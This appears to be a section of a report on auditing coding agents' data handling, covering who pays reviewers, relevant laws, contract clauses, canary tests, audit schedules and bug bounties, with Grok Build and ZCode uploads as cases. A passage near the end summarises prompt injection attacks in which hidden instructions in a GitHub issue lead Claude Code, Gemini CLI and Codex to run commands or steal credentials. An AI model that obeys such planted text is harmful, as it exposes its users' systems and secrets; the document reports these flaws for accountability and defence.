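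Customers have biases too. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises a study in which people who rated companies for a paying investor leaned towards the investor's existing position. A bank that has just given an agent to 5,000 developers would prefer a favourable review, while one that wants to leave its contract early would prefer an unfavourable one. In the study, scrutiny by more sophisticated investors reduced the bias. A customer group that includes both enthusiasts and doubters might have a similar effect, and so would publishing the report.

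Insurers have a financial reason to want accurate reviews, since they pay for the losses. US car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which buys many of its test cars from dealers as an ordinary customer would. In 2012 it added a test for crashes that hit only the front corner on the driver's side, and manufacturers strengthened their cars. In 2016 it tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had done well on the driver's side, and only one earned the top rating. Several manufacturers had evidently improved only the side they knew the institute would test. A coding agent vendor that knows the canary tests in advance could likewise fix only what they cover.

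No insurer appears to run public tests of what coding agents upload, and an insurer whose policies don't cover leaked source code would have no reason to start.

The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF) is an American non-profit that arranges security reviews of open-source software. In 2016 it used donations, including one from the search company DuckDuckGo, to hire the French firm QuarksLab to examine VeraCrypt, the main successor to the encryption program TrueCrypt. QuarksLab found eight critical vulnerabilities, and OSTIF published the results after the developer had fixed most of them.

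OSTIF could commission a review of the published clients of Codex, Grok Build or ZCode without involving the vendor in choosing the reviewer, but it would need the vendor's consent to examine the servers. Donors can also create conflicts of interest. Google has paid for several OSTIF reviews since 2021. That did no harm when the subject was a program like Git, but it would look bad if the subject were Google's own Antigravity or one of its rivals.

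Under the regulator route, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order a review of a bank by an outside expert. The authority can either approve the bank's choice of expert or appoint one itself, and the bank pays either way. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gave the data protection regulator a similar power to require a company to pay for a report by an approved person. The company nominates that person, but the regulator can reject the nominee. This power could apply to a coding agent vendor that handles personal data under British law, though the regulator doesn't seem to have used it on one.

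Brundage and colleagues list several other ways to pay auditors, including an industry levy and a fund run by a regulator, but recommend none of them yet because they have been tested so little. A levy for coding agents need not be expensive. At £25,000 per review, two reviews a year for six agents would cost £300,000, and repeating a fifth of the work would add £60,000, so each vendor would pay £60,000 a year into the fund. A neutral party would draw the reviewers from a list of qualified firms. The difficult part is getting the vendors to join, since those with something to hide would stay out. Large customers could help by buying only from members.

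### Does the law already require independent selection?

Several legal systems make companies submit to outside reviews. They generally restrict the company's choice of reviewer but seldom remove it.

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires very large online platforms and search engines to undergo and pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor must not have sold the company related services in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards. It can't audit the same company for more than ten years in a row, and its fee can't depend on the result. If the audit opinion is not "positive", the company has a month to adopt a report on how it will carry out the recommendations, or explain why it won't.

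Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), the company picks the auditor and must check the auditor's independence before hiring it. The company may not influence the auditor's methods or conclusions. The contract must be attached to the audit report as an annex, which is a good idea for any review. But under the regulation, the audit criteria should be based on the benchmarks the company uses to monitor its own compliance. The auditor can criticise those benchmarks, but a company that chooses convenient ones still starts with an advantage.

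These rules look similar to Gujarat's before the experiment. In both, the company chooses and pays the auditor, and the law adds time limits and conditions on independence. The EU has a stronger regulator reading the results, and much of each report becomes public. But the EU neither assigns auditors at random nor routinely repeats their tests, so the Gujarat experiment gives some reason to expect lenient audits.

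Article 37 applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that either distribute users' content to the public or search the web. Neither is a coding agent's main function, so the article does not cover coding agents. If the same vendor also runs a large search service, the audit covers only that service.

China's measures on personal information protection audits took effect on 1 May 2025. Companies that handle the personal information of more than 10 million people must audit their compliance at least once every two years, but may do the audit themselves. The authorities can order an outside audit if they find serious risks, if the processing may harm many people, or after a leak that affects at least a million people, or 100,000 where the information is sensitive. The company selects the outside auditor in line with the authority's requirements, pays for the work and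 sends the authority the report. The same auditor can't examine the same company more than three times in a row.

These measures can cover a coding agent, but only its handling of personal information. ZCode collected project histories, which usually include developers' names and email addresses, so an order based on harm to many people seems possible, though there is no public sign of one. An audit under these measures also wouldn't have to consider source code without personal information, which was the main concern of many of ZCode's business users.

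In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) usually requires outside assessors after accusing a company of misleading or unfair conduct. Its 2021 order against Zoom is typical. The FTC had accused the video-call company of claiming that its calls had end-to-end encryption when Zoom held keys that could decrypt them. Zoom must now obtain an outside assessment of its security programme every two years for 20 years. Zoom proposes and pays the assessor, but an FTC official can reject the choice. The assessor can't base its findings on management's word alone and must keep its working papers for the FTC.

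Under a 2012 FTC order, Facebook hired PricewaterhouseCoopers to assess its privacy programme, and the FTC had to approve the choice. The firm concluded that the programme had worked effectively between February 2015 and February 2017, even though Facebook learned during that period that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of its users through an app. The FTC's approval of the assessor had not prevented this. After this experience, the FTC issued a new order in 2019 with stricter rules for the assessment itself, including that the assessor must rely on its own fact-gathering and testing, not primarily on what Facebook's managers say.

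An FTC order could apply to a coding agent vendor that made false claims about its privacy settings. The order probably wouldn't have to be limited to personal data, because the FTC's main power covers deception in general. But the FTC first has to bring a case, and it doesn't seem to have issued such an order against a coding agent vendor. The assessor would also start work long after the conduct that led to the order.

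The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will apply to many coding agents, since it covers software sold in the EU, but it will not normally require an outside reviewer. Manufacturers of ordinary products can assess their own compliance. Some more sensitive products, such as firewalls, need an assessment by an accredited body, which the manufacturer chooses and pays. The Act's list of sensitive products also includes web browsers, password managers and operating systems, whose makers can still assess themselves if they follow approved standards. Coding agents are not on the list, which looks odd because they can read the files of all the products that are. The list dates from 2024, when few people used such agents, and the European Commission can amend it.

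None of these laws would therefore have given Grok Build's or ZCode's users an independently selected reviewer before the uploads came to light.

### The case for letting the vendor choose

Vendors have some good reasons to choose their own reviewers. They can sign a contract within a day, while a customer group may need months to agree on a budget. A vendor is also more likely to open its servers to a firm it trusts with its secrets. The vendor knows what skills the job requires, while a random draw might send a cryptographer to examine a billing system. A large audit firm also has a reputation to protect, and one dishonest report could cost it far more than a single vendor pays.

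ZCode is a useful test of these arguments because Z.ai invited both reviewers itself. Z.ai announced their results on 21 September, three days after its apology, much faster than any other route in the table would have allowed.

Investors seem to have needed that speed more than users did. Z.ai said on the 18th that it had already fixed the problem, so users were mostly waiting to learn what had happened to their code. Securities Times reported that Z.ai's share price recovered when the company announced it had finished its corrections. A preliminary finding on the client after three days, followed by a slower one on storage, would have suited users better.

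The argument about access is fairly sound. The reviewers confirmed the state of a storage bucket that ferstar, the developer who exposed the uploads, could not have lawfully inspected. But the findings Z.ai released cover only that bucket and one version of the client. A vendor's consent to access is much less useful when the vendor also decides what the reviewer examines.

The reviewers' expertise made little difference. CAICT and NSFOCUS both have capable engineers, but checking that a storage bucket is empty takes little skill. Checking the client took more skill, but a reviewer chosen by the vendor was least necessary there because the code was published. According to Stan, ferstar examined it uninvited and agreed that the upload function was gone.

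The reputation argument is the weakest. A reviewer risks its reputation only if the public can read what it concluded, and Z.ai has released only its own summary. The Indian Express reported Z.ai as saying that the independent assessment had found the code deleted and "not retained by the cloud platform", but in the Chinese statement the promise about retention was Z.ai's own, not the reviewers' finding. The reviewers may agree with it, and they haven't publicly disputed it, but nobody can hold them responsible for a statement they didn't write.

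Z.ai also promised a monthly audit report, which means regular work for a reviewer. CAICT and NSFOCUS were obvious candidates, so both may have had a reason to please Z.ai in September. There is no evidence that this affected their findings, but Z.ai could easily have avoided the question by choosing only the reviewer for the quick check of the client and letting its business customers name another for the storage review and the monthly reports. Chengming Technology and other companies were already demanding answers that weekend, so Z.ai would have had little trouble finding customers willing to do this.

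## Writing the terms of a review

Once a commissioner has chosen a reviewer, the contract largely determines what the reviewer can conclude. For example, outsiders can't tell whether Z.ai's terms allowed its two reviewers to look beyond one storage bucket and one version of the client.

A document commissioning a review of a coding agent needs twelve clauses, in roughly this order: claims, versions and dates, scope, preservation of evidence, access, staff time, conflicts of interest, customer data, publication, corrections, retesting and liability. A careful reader can usually tell from the final report if a clause was missing.

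### Turning a promise into claims that can fail

Almost every word is ambiguous in a vendor promise such as "We do not keep your code." "We" may leave out the cloud host and the company that runs the model. "Keep" could mean storing the code for a year or for a minute after the task ends. "Your" might cover only business accounts, and "code" might exclude the project history or a search index built from the code.

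The contract should replace the promise with claims that a test could disprove. The time limits below are examples, and the vendor should have to state its own before the review starts.

| Claim | Pass condition | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor deletes file contents within 24 hours of a session | A search 24 hours later finds none of the session's canaries in any live system | Storage inventory; searches that the reviewer runs with its own login |
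| Suppliers delete them equally fast | The same search finds nothing at the model provider, cloud host or error-logging service | List of suppliers; their contracts; search results or deletion records from each |
| No backup survives for more than 30 days | By day 32, no backup contains the canaries | Backup listings; a backup that the reviewer restores and searches |
| Nothing derived from the code outlives it | The test project's index and summaries disappear within the same 24 hours | Index listings before and after; a list of every program that reads the code |
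| The vendor has deleted all earlier uploads | Every recorded arrival has a matching deletion, and the logs show no copies | Arrival notices; deletion records; access logs |
| The vendor has never trained on the code | No program that read the stored code fed a training dataset | Access logs since launch; training data records; interviews |

A search may find nothing because it is faulty. The reviewer should therefore first plant a canary inside a compressed file in the vendor's storage and confirm that the search finds it.

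The contract also has to specify how many sessions to test. If a fault affects a share *p* of sessions at random, *n* test sessions will all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. If the fault affects one session in ten, twenty test sessions will miss it about 12% of the time. If it affects one in a hundred, the reviewer needs about 300 sessions to bring the risk of missing it below 5%, which a script can run overnight. More sessions don't help if the fault affects only certain accounts or countries, so the reviewer has to vary those too.

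Brundage and colleagues recommend fixing the questions, measurements and success criteria before anyone knows the results, as scientists do when they preregister a study. They also want auditors to choose their own methods and widen the inquiry if they find something unexpected. A contract can allow both if the auditors label any later tests as additions in their report.

Without agreed claims, the reviewer judges the vendor against its own description of itself. The report then contains conclusions that no evidence could contradict, such as "the company takes appropriate measures to protect customer code".

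### Versions, dates and scope

The version clause should require the hash of each client tested, the dates of the tests and a copy of the remote settings in force. A good model from another field is NCC Group's review of Zebra, a program for running the Zcash cryptocurrency network. *Public Report* (Alimi, 2023) gives the exact branch of the code, lists the modules that received most attention, and records that five consultants spent 60 person-days on the work.

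If customers are worried about a past incident, the clause also has to include the version that caused it. Z.ai's statement names version 3.14.0, but that was the repaired version, and the published findings don't describe the earlier clients that made the uploads. A report without a version clause typically refers to "the current version" or "the ZCode client", and a year later readers can't tell which program it means.

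The scope clause should describe systems by what they do. For example, "every system that receives, stores or processes data from the agent" covers a forgotten test bucket that a clause naming only "the bucket zcode-prod" would miss. Brundage and colleagues call the underlying mistake "portfolio blindness", where an auditor examines a company's most visible or best-behaved system and readers take the result, which may be accurate for that system, as true of the whole company.

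Readers can easily recognise a narrow scope if the report lists what the review excluded and why. If it doesn't, they can look for conclusions about the whole company that rest on a single named server.

### An order to preserve the evidence

Z.ai deleted the uploads before its reviewers arrived, so a preservation clause in their contracts would have come too late. Business customers can avoid this problem by putting the order into the contract under which they buy the agent, so that it already binds the vendor when someone reports a problem. It could read like this:

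1. When the vendor learns of a credible report of an undisclosed transfer, it immediately suspends deletion of its storage inventories, its access, deletion and key logs, the history of its remote settings, and the client's complete commit history.
2. Within 48 hours, it gives the reviewer a copy of these records, along with a signed list of anything it has already deleted.
3. It cuts off access to the uploaded files but does not delete them until the reviewer confirms in writing that the copied records are complete and readable.
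4. If the law or a danger to customers requires faster deletion, or if the reviewer takes longer than five days to reply, the vendor may delete the files. It may not delete the records.
5. The reviewer's report states whether the vendor complied.

The order also needs an end date, perhaps a year after the report, because access logs contain personal data too. It should cover public material such as release notes and privacy policies, which are easy to save.

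The commit history belongs on the list because a vendor can publish its code without its history. ZCode's public repository contains only two commits, according to Stan.

If customer data is gone by the time of the review and nobody has preserved the evidence, the reviewer can report finding none, but not how much there had been, how old it was or who had opened it.

### Access and staff time

The access clause should give the reviewer its own read-only accounts on the vendor's systems and the right to interview engineers without their managers present. It should also name someone who can settle access disputes within a few days, since a vendor could otherwise use up the review period by arguing.

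Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting secrets by giving auditors monitored company laptops or having them work on the company's premises. They also want to prevent the company from watching the tests. These aims conflict, because a company that monitors the laptop can see which data the auditor is searching. To avoid this, a third party could hold the monitoring records and release them only if someone suspects a leak.

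Under one proposal, if a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors would draw an adverse inference, meaning that they would count the refusal against the company. For a coding agent, the contract could require the report to mark the affected claim "not supported" rather than "not tested", which sounds as if the reviewer ran out of time. Phrases like "management confirmed" and "we were informed that" are signs of poor access, especially beside claims about storage or training.

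The contract should have a separate clause on staff time, because two people can't properly test a long list of claims in a weekend. The clause should set a minimum number of person-days for the client and another for the servers. If it sets only a total, the reviewer may spend most of the time on the client, which is easier to examine. As a rough guess, a first review might need 10 days on the client, 20 on storage and logs, and 10 on interviews and writing. Reports on rushed reviews often omit the staff time.

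### Conflicts of interest and customer data

The contract should require the reviewer to disclose every business tie to the vendor, including ones that involve no fee. NSFOCUS, which confirmed the deletion of ZCode's bucket, has such a tie to ZCode's vendor, Zhipu. Its security product, NSFOCUS AI, uses an AI model to find software flaws, and NSFOCUS credits "deep integration" with Zhipu's GLM-5.2 for one of the product's benchmark results. After switching to the newer GLM-5.3, the product solved 1,432 of 1,507 tasks, which NSFOCUS advertised as the top score in the world.

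NSFOCUS sells a product based on Zhipu's model, so it has some interest in Zhipu's reputation. Z.ai's statement about the reviews did not mention this connection, and disclosing it would have let readers judge whether it mattered. The connection doesn't show that NSFOCUS softened its findings, and NSFOCUS may not need Zhipu's goodwill, since Zhipu has released many of its models for anyone to run.

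Brundage and colleagues would go further than disclosure. They say that:

- the fee must not depend on the result;
- the lead auditor should own no shares in the audited company;
- audit firms should keep audits strictly separate from consulting;
- people who move between the two companies should observe a waiting period;
- an audit firm should not depend on one client for a large part of its income.

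Other professions often set the last limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. According to the paper, such a low limit probably wouldn't work in frontier AI, where there are few clients. Security firms have many other clients, so a commissioner could reasonably insist on the low limit for a review of a coding agent.

The customer data clause protects people who never agreed to let a reviewer read their code. It should require the reviewer to start with file lists and logs, open files only with the owner's consent, and delete any copies by a fixed date. It should also name the AI tools the reviewer may use, because pasting a customer's code into another company's coding agent sends the code to that company.

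Without this clause, cautious reviewers may refuse to open any files, so they won't report what the uploads contained. Less cautious reviewers will make new copies of the code without reporting what happened to those copies.

### From the draft to the published report

The publication clause should let the reviewer publish the report itself by a fixed date, such as 30 days after finishing it. The vendor may ask to remove unfixed flaws, passwords and customers' names, but the report should mark each removal. If the vendor publishes a summary, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to confirm that the summary is fair.

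A review of Zoo, a maker of computer-aided design software, shows why readers need the reviewer's list of findings as well as the company's summary. Zoo's summary of its 2024 review by Trail of Bits reports no flaw that let attackers run their own code on its systems, several ways to crash the service, and a chain of web flaws that could have let someone steal a user's login session. Trail of Bits lists all 14 findings with severity ratings. Zoo's summary describes the most serious finding fairly but omits "Plaintext secrets in the infrastructure repository", which was rated medium. Zoo's customers can learn of that finding only because Trail of Bits published its own list.

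The vendor should also have a chance to correct mistakes, because an avoidable error may discredit the whole report. A week is enough. The contract should limit corrections to facts, require them in writing and leave the final wording to the reviewer, who can then print any remaining objections beside the findings. Without these limits, the vendor tends to get the findings changed until they are vague and it has no objections left to print.

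A retesting clause should require the reviewer to test the repaired version, record its hash and date, and leave the original finding in the report. Otherwise a problem may be listed as "resolved" on the vendor's word. Z.ai brought in its reviewers after making the repairs, so the results it published resemble those of a retest with no original test for comparison.

The liability clause is the hardest to get right. Reviewers normally promise very little. In *Zcash Zebra Security Assessment* (Kircanski, Pornin and colleagues, 2023), the full report of the Zebra review, NCC Group accepts no responsibility for errors or for damage that results from using the report. 林 and 郑 point out that securities law can make the auditors of listed companies pay for a false report, and they see nothing comparable behind reviews of agents.

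Making reviewers fully liable would probably backfire, though. Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors have far less money than AI developers and might turn down the riskiest systems, which most need review. A vendor could also sue over an honest report that lowered its share price.

A sensible compromise is to cap liability for ordinary mistakes at a few times the fee, with no cap for deliberate falsehoods. The vendor should promise not to sue over findings made in good faith, and the contract should specify whether customers may rely on the report. Good firms use broad disclaimers too, so a disclaimer is not a warning sign. It is more worrying when a vendor advertises a report as proof of safety but the report's terms allow only the vendor to rely on it.

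### The January 2026 proposal for auditing AI companies

The proposal by Brundage and colleagues is the most detailed recent attempt to set terms like these for AI. It appeared in January 2026 with the launch of AVERI, a non-profit institute founded by Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI. Fortune (2026) likened the lowest of its four levels of assurance to the outside testing that AI labs already arrange. The levels tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

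| Level | Length | Main evidence | What it can still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests of one system, some internal documents and formal statements by staff | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Deeper technical access, internal records, interviews across departments and some continuous monitoring | Hidden systems and long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
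| 3, high | Several years | Access to all systems and authority to examine any concern | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Hardware checks, short-notice inspections and several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The paper calls its cost estimates very uncertain. It recommends level 1 for all frontier AI developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. It considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible.

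Much of this is designed for whole AI companies. At the higher levels, auditors have to look for secret training runs, account for the company's computing power and check chips for tampering. Even level 1 includes tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. None of that is needed to find out whether a coding agent uploads a repository, so a review of one agent should cost much less. At £1,000 a day, the 40 days suggested above would cost £40,000.

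The levels are useful, but a report on a coding agent should give one for each claim rather than one for the whole review. Anyone can test what the client sends without trusting the vendor, so even a short review can catch deliberate concealment in that area. Claims about storage need internal records and interviews, which puts them nearer level 2, and a company determined to hide a second storage bucket could still succeed. Z.ai's storage reviews were probably below level 1, since they seem to have taken days rather than weeks.

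The proposal also has four categories of risk, and a vendor that deliberately collects too much data, which is a concern with coding agents, doesn't clearly fit any of them. The categories are misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as addiction. Information security includes, for example, theft of user data. Auditors are also supposed to check the company's own safety and security claims, which might include a privacy promise. A commissioner who borrows the framework should explicitly add what the vendor does with data, rather than rely on that check to cover it.

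Brundage and colleagues want each certification to list the conditions it depends on, and to lapse or drop a level when one of them changes materially. They proposed this for companies, but it fits coding agents even better. They concede that nobody agrees on how large a change in an AI model should count as material. For how an agent handles data, the list of material changes is fairly short: a new destination, a new type of data, a changed default, or wider access to stored code.

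### How often to check

Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should check each part of a company about as often as that part changes. A fixed schedule can fail badly for a coding agent.

If a vendor releases a new version every week and a reviewer examines one version a month, the reviews cover 12 of the 52 versions released in a year. An upload that exists in only one version therefore has about a 23% chance of being in a version that someone reviews. ZCode released new versions even more often than weekly in September, so the monthly audits that Z.ai promised would have the same weakness if each examined a single version.

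Remote settings are worse. 林 and 郑 report that Claude Code fetches its settings every hour, which gives the vendor 720 chances to change them in a 30-day month. Most fetches will return the same settings, but a reviewer who tests on one day can't know that.

Suppose a vendor switches on an upload for three days in a 30-day month. A test on one random day has a 10% chance of catching it, and tests on four random days have about a 36% chance. A daily test would catch it if the test account is among those affected. If the vendor switches the upload on for only an hour, even a daily test will probably miss it.

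How quickly something can change is only half of the calculation. The other half is how much harm it can do before the next check. A client can upload a repository in minutes, and nobody can call it back. A vendor that promises deletion within 30 days can't break that promise for any file until day 31, so checking every hour would be pointless. Together, these two considerations suggest a schedule like this:

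| What to check | How often | How |
|---|---|---|
| Remote settings, destinations and amounts sent | Continuously | Save every settings reply and flag changes; compare traffic with what the vendor has declared |
| Client software | Every release | Run the canary tests automatically; have a person read changes to the code that opens files or connections |
| Retention and backups | Monthly | Search for canaries that should have expired |
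| Access to stored code and keys | Every three months | Compare a sample of the access logs with the reasons staff gave |
| Rules for training data, staff training and incident plans | Yearly | Read the records and interview staff |
| Any incident, or a new feature that reads whole repositories | At once | Repeat the affected tests |

Machines can do nearly all of the continuous work. But a test account receives only its own settings, and the vendor may send different ones to other users, so the contract should also require the vendor to give the reviewer the server's record of every settings change, including which accounts it affected.

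### Destination lists and transfer logs

林 and 郑 propose two measures that would make these checks easier. Vendors would publish the addresses their agents contact and the types of data they send there, and each client would keep a log on the user's machine of every transfer. Whoever commissions a review can write both measures into a contract without waiting for a law.

A public list of destinations makes it clear when an agent's traffic is a breach. When cereblab saw Grok Build sending data to a Google storage address, somebody still had to establish that this wasn't an ordinary part of the service. If there had been a list, any user with a traffic capture tool could have seen that the address was missing from it, or that the vendor had declared the address for crash reports while the agent was sending gigabytes there.

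A vendor can evade the list by declaring a cloud provider's whole domain, which thousands of unrelated services share. It can also describe everything as "service data", or send the upload to the same address as the model requests. Claude Code's hidden markers travelled inside model requests, so a list of addresses would not have exposed them. The list also doesn't show where the vendor's servers forward the data.

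Even a list written in good faith can go out of date, for example when an engineer adds an error-reporting service and forgets to declare it. To prevent this, the contract should require a new list with every release, with exact addresses and a purpose and normal maximum size for each. The vendor's automatic tests can then block any release that contacts an undeclared address.

The log would record what happened on a particular machine. Each entry should give the time, destination, size, type of data and the action that triggered the transfer, and the names and hashes of the files included. The client has to write the entry before it encrypts anything. ferstar could not open the package on his own disk, but he could have learned from such a log what was in it.

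The log's main weakness is that the vendor writes the program that keeps it. A dishonest vendor could omit a transfer or label a repository as "diagnostics". An honest vendor could also leave out transfers by mistake. Grok Build, for example, did its uploading in a separate process, which a log covering only the main process would not have recorded. Commands that the agent runs can also send data without the client measuring it.

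The reviewer can test the log by comparing it with a wire capture from the same day. If the log adds up to 48 MB and the capture to 51 MB, encryption and repeated attempts probably explain the difference. If the capture shows 900 MB, something is missing from the log. Equal totals don't prove that the labels are right, so the reviewer should also decrypt a sample and match the contents to the hashes.

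The log is sensitive too, because file names can reveal secret projects. It should stay on the user's machine, and the user should be able to export and delete it. The client must also leave the log out of its own uploads. This can't be taken for granted, since 林 and 郑 report that ZCode packed its global configuration into every snapshot.

If a contract can require the log or the list but not both, the log is more useful to a company investigating an incident. The list helps more people, because one outsider with a capture tool can check it for everyone. Neither shows what the vendor stores.

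### Checklist for reading a published report

A complete report is easy to recognise from its table of contents. Least Authority's *Zebra NU6.1 Network Upgrade Security Audit Report* (2025) has headings for the project dates, the review team, the exact code examined, the areas of concern, the findings and the scope. For a coding agent, a reader should ask:

1. Did the reviewer publish the report, or confirm that the vendor's copy is complete?
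2. Which versions did it test, on what dates, and for how many person-days?
3. Who chose and paid the reviewer, and what other business do they have together?
4. What claims did it test, and what result would have counted as a failure?
5. Did it examine the servers, and what did it exclude or fail to get access to?
6. Which conclusions rest on the reviewer's own evidence, and which on the vendor's word?
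7. What had the vendor deleted or repaired before the reviewer arrived?
8. Does the report keep the original findings after a retest, and print the vendor's objections?
9. What has changed in the client, its settings or its destinations since then?

Sometimes there is no report to read, only a summary by the vendor. The usual signs are:

- The findings appear only in the vendor's announcement or in news articles that quote it.
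- The announcement names the reviewing organisation but no people, dates or exclusions.
- The vendor's own promises stand next to the reviewer's findings, with nothing to separate them.
- Every finding is favourable.
- The vendor says that the full report will follow, but gives no date.

Z.ai's announcement of 21 September 2026 shows all five.

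## Running a standing vulnerability bounty

A commissioned review ends when the reviewer delivers the report, but the client software keeps changing. A vulnerability bounty, which is a standing offer to pay outsiders for reports of security flaws within a stated scope, can stay open all year. SpaceXAI and Z.ai both turned to bounties after developers exposed the companies' uploads.

### The life of a report

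A report normally goes through seven stages:

1. Scope: the vendor lists the products and the kinds of flaw it will pay for.
2. Submission: a researcher privately sends the vendor a description and the steps to reproduce the flaw, often through a platform such as HackerOne.
3. Confirmation: the vendor's engineers try to reproduce the flaw and check whether someone else has already reported it. Usually only the first report earns money.
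4. Severity rating: many vendors use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. X, the social network whose bounty also covers Grok, combines impact and likelihood on a five-by-five grid.
5. Payment: the vendor sets an amount based on the severity.
6. Repair: the vendor fixes the flaw, and the researcher may test the fix.
7. Disclosure: the researcher or the vendor publishes the details.

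*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) found that most reports submitted to Google don't lead to a bug for a product team to fix. The vendor makes nearly all the decisions in a bounty program. Under xAI's rules from February 2026, for example, the company never has to pay for a submission.

A company can have a disclosure policy, which sets out where researchers should send reports and what they can expect, without offering a bounty. CodeAI's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, for example, states that the organisation has paused its paid programme but still accepts reports by email.

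A bounty pays only for findings, so if no reports arrive, the vendor can't tell whether the product is sound or nobody looked. A commissioned reviewer is paid for their time even if they find nothing, and their report lists what they examined.

### Does an intended upload count?

Most bounty programs, like most penetration tests, look for things an attacker could do that the vendor didn't intend. GitHub, for example, asks researchers to demonstrate what an attacker could achieve. By that standard, an upload that the vendor built on purpose isn't a vulnerability.

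Such rules depend on what the vendor intended, but users care about what they were told. A researcher who reports a deliberate upload has three possible arguments:

- The upload exposes passwords to anyone who breaks into the vendor's storage. This is a real security risk, but a vendor can reply that the same is true of everything it stores.
- A privacy setting fails to stop the upload. This is probably the best argument, because the setting is broken even if the upload is intentional.
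- The documentation doesn't mention the upload. Vendors may treat this as a mistake in the documentation, which earns little.

Under its rules of May 2026, Anthropic pays $100, at its discretion, for a report that leads it to describe a security risk in its documentation. GitHub gives branded gifts instead of cash for low-risk findings that lead to a fix in code or documentation. A researcher who reports an undisclosed upload could therefore receive only $100 or a branded gift if the vendor responds by disclosing it.

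### SpaceXAI's bounty was already running

Cantina wrongly says that SpaceXAI "launched" a bounty after the Grok Build uploads. Its claim that the bounty pays for the kind of discovery Cantina had made is doubtful.

Dated versions of X's bounty rules on HackerOne go back to at least October 2024. By February 2026, xAI's security page directed researchers there. traeai (2026) reposted the company's 15 July message inviting people to report issues, and its link led to the same programme. The top reward stayed at $20,000, while the minimum was $250 in February and $100 in the July announcement, as quoted by Slashdot.

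Grok Build itself was already in scope a month before the upload became public. *X (Formerly Twitter)*, an entry in a bounty directory, listed `grok-build-cli` as eligible for rewards by 12 June 2026.

But a bounty can cover a product without covering every finding about it. X required every report to demonstrate "security impact", and its rules had no category for the company's own data collection. A researcher who reported the upload in June could have argued that it exposed passwords, but X would have decided whether to accept that argument. The researcher would also have had to stay silent until X closed the report.

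An earlier case, which did involve an attacker, suggests that X might have refused. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported ways for attackers to make Grok leak data. Willison's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* quotes him as saying that xAI closed all the reports as "Informational", a rating that earns no bounty.

The July announcement therefore mostly publicised an existing programme. That probably brought in more reports, but SpaceXAI doesn't seem to have added a rule that clearly covers its own uploads.

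### The vendors' written rules

Z.ai has published even less. The Standard reported in September that the company would set up a process for reporting vulnerabilities and pay according to severity, but it does not seem to have published a scope, payment amounts or rules since.

The table compares the five vendors. Google's figures come from TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* and Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000*. OpenAI's maximum comes from GReverse's *OpenAI's New Safety Program* (2026), a weaker source.

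| Vendor | Rewards | Limits that matter for data behaviour | Secrecy | Safe harbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | $100–$20,000 | Must show security impact; payment at the company's discretion | No publication before the report is closed | None in X's rules as of June 2026 |
| Z.ai | Promised, no amounts | No published rules | No published rules | No published rules |
| Anthropic | $100 for some minor reports; no full range in the rules | Excludes compromises involving an insider | No details to anyone before Anthropic confirms in writing | Yes, if Anthropic judges that the researcher acted in good faith |
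| OpenAI | Up to $100,000 | Safety programme covers data theft by outsiders; other harm case by case | Confidential until OpenAI agrees, under its 2025 policy | Yes, for research that follows the policy |
| Google | Up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses; $15,000 for theft of sensitive data | Written around attacks on a victim's account or data | Asks for reasonable notice before publication | Unclear |

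OpenAI's rules come closest to covering an intended upload. OpenAI (2026) created its Safety Bug Bounty in March for problems that don't meet the definition of a security vulnerability. Most of the listed categories involve an attacker. One is hidden text that tricks an agent into leaking a user's data, which has to work at least half the time to qualify. But the company may also pay for flaws outside these categories if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix. An undisclosed upload could meet both conditions if OpenAI agreed that it was harmful.

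Anthropic excludes compromises "involving an insider", presumably to rule out those that rely on bribed or malicious employees. The company could also use this exclusion to reject a report about something its own engineers built, though no public case shows it doing so.

The reward also depends on the product. According to SecurityWeek, Google puts Jules, one of its coding agents, in the second of three tiers, below Search and the Gemini apps. Anthropic treats new features in preview or beta as less important for their first month. Paying less at that stage has a drawback, because a product may already be collecting data, as Grok Build did by default during its early beta.

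Researchers also can't assume that one company's promise covers its affiliates. SpaceX has had a separate bounty with an explicit safe harbour, but X's rules contain no such clause. xAI's rules limit the damages a researcher could recover from the company to $200.

### How vendors handled an ordinary flaw

Vendors respond differently when an attacker is involved. At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, the security company Novee presented flaws in Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) describes how an attacker could start each attack by posting a single issue, or problem report, on GitHub. An agent that processed issues automatically would read and follow the attacker's hidden instructions.

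With Claude Code, the attacker could run commands and steal credentials. Anthropic released several patches and gave the flaw a CVE number, which identifies it in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Google rated the Gemini CLI flaw 10 out of 10 and changed how the program decides what to trust when it runs unattended. With Codex, the attacker could plant instructions in a file that later stages of the work would read. OpenAI separated those stages in its own repository and warned users not to trust the file, but Novee said other organisations with similar setups could still be vulnerable.

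All three vendors knew how to classify these reports because each involved an outsider gaining access that nobody had meant to give. None of them had to decide whether something it had planned for its own product was a flaw. The bounty rules would need a new category before vendors could handle a report like cereblab's as easily.

Even ordinary flaws can earn very little, though. According to BestHub's *Prompt Injection Threat*, an earlier attack of the same general kind earned $100 from Anthropic after 39 days, $1,337 from Google after 83 days, and $500 from GitHub after 24 days.

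### What bounties buy

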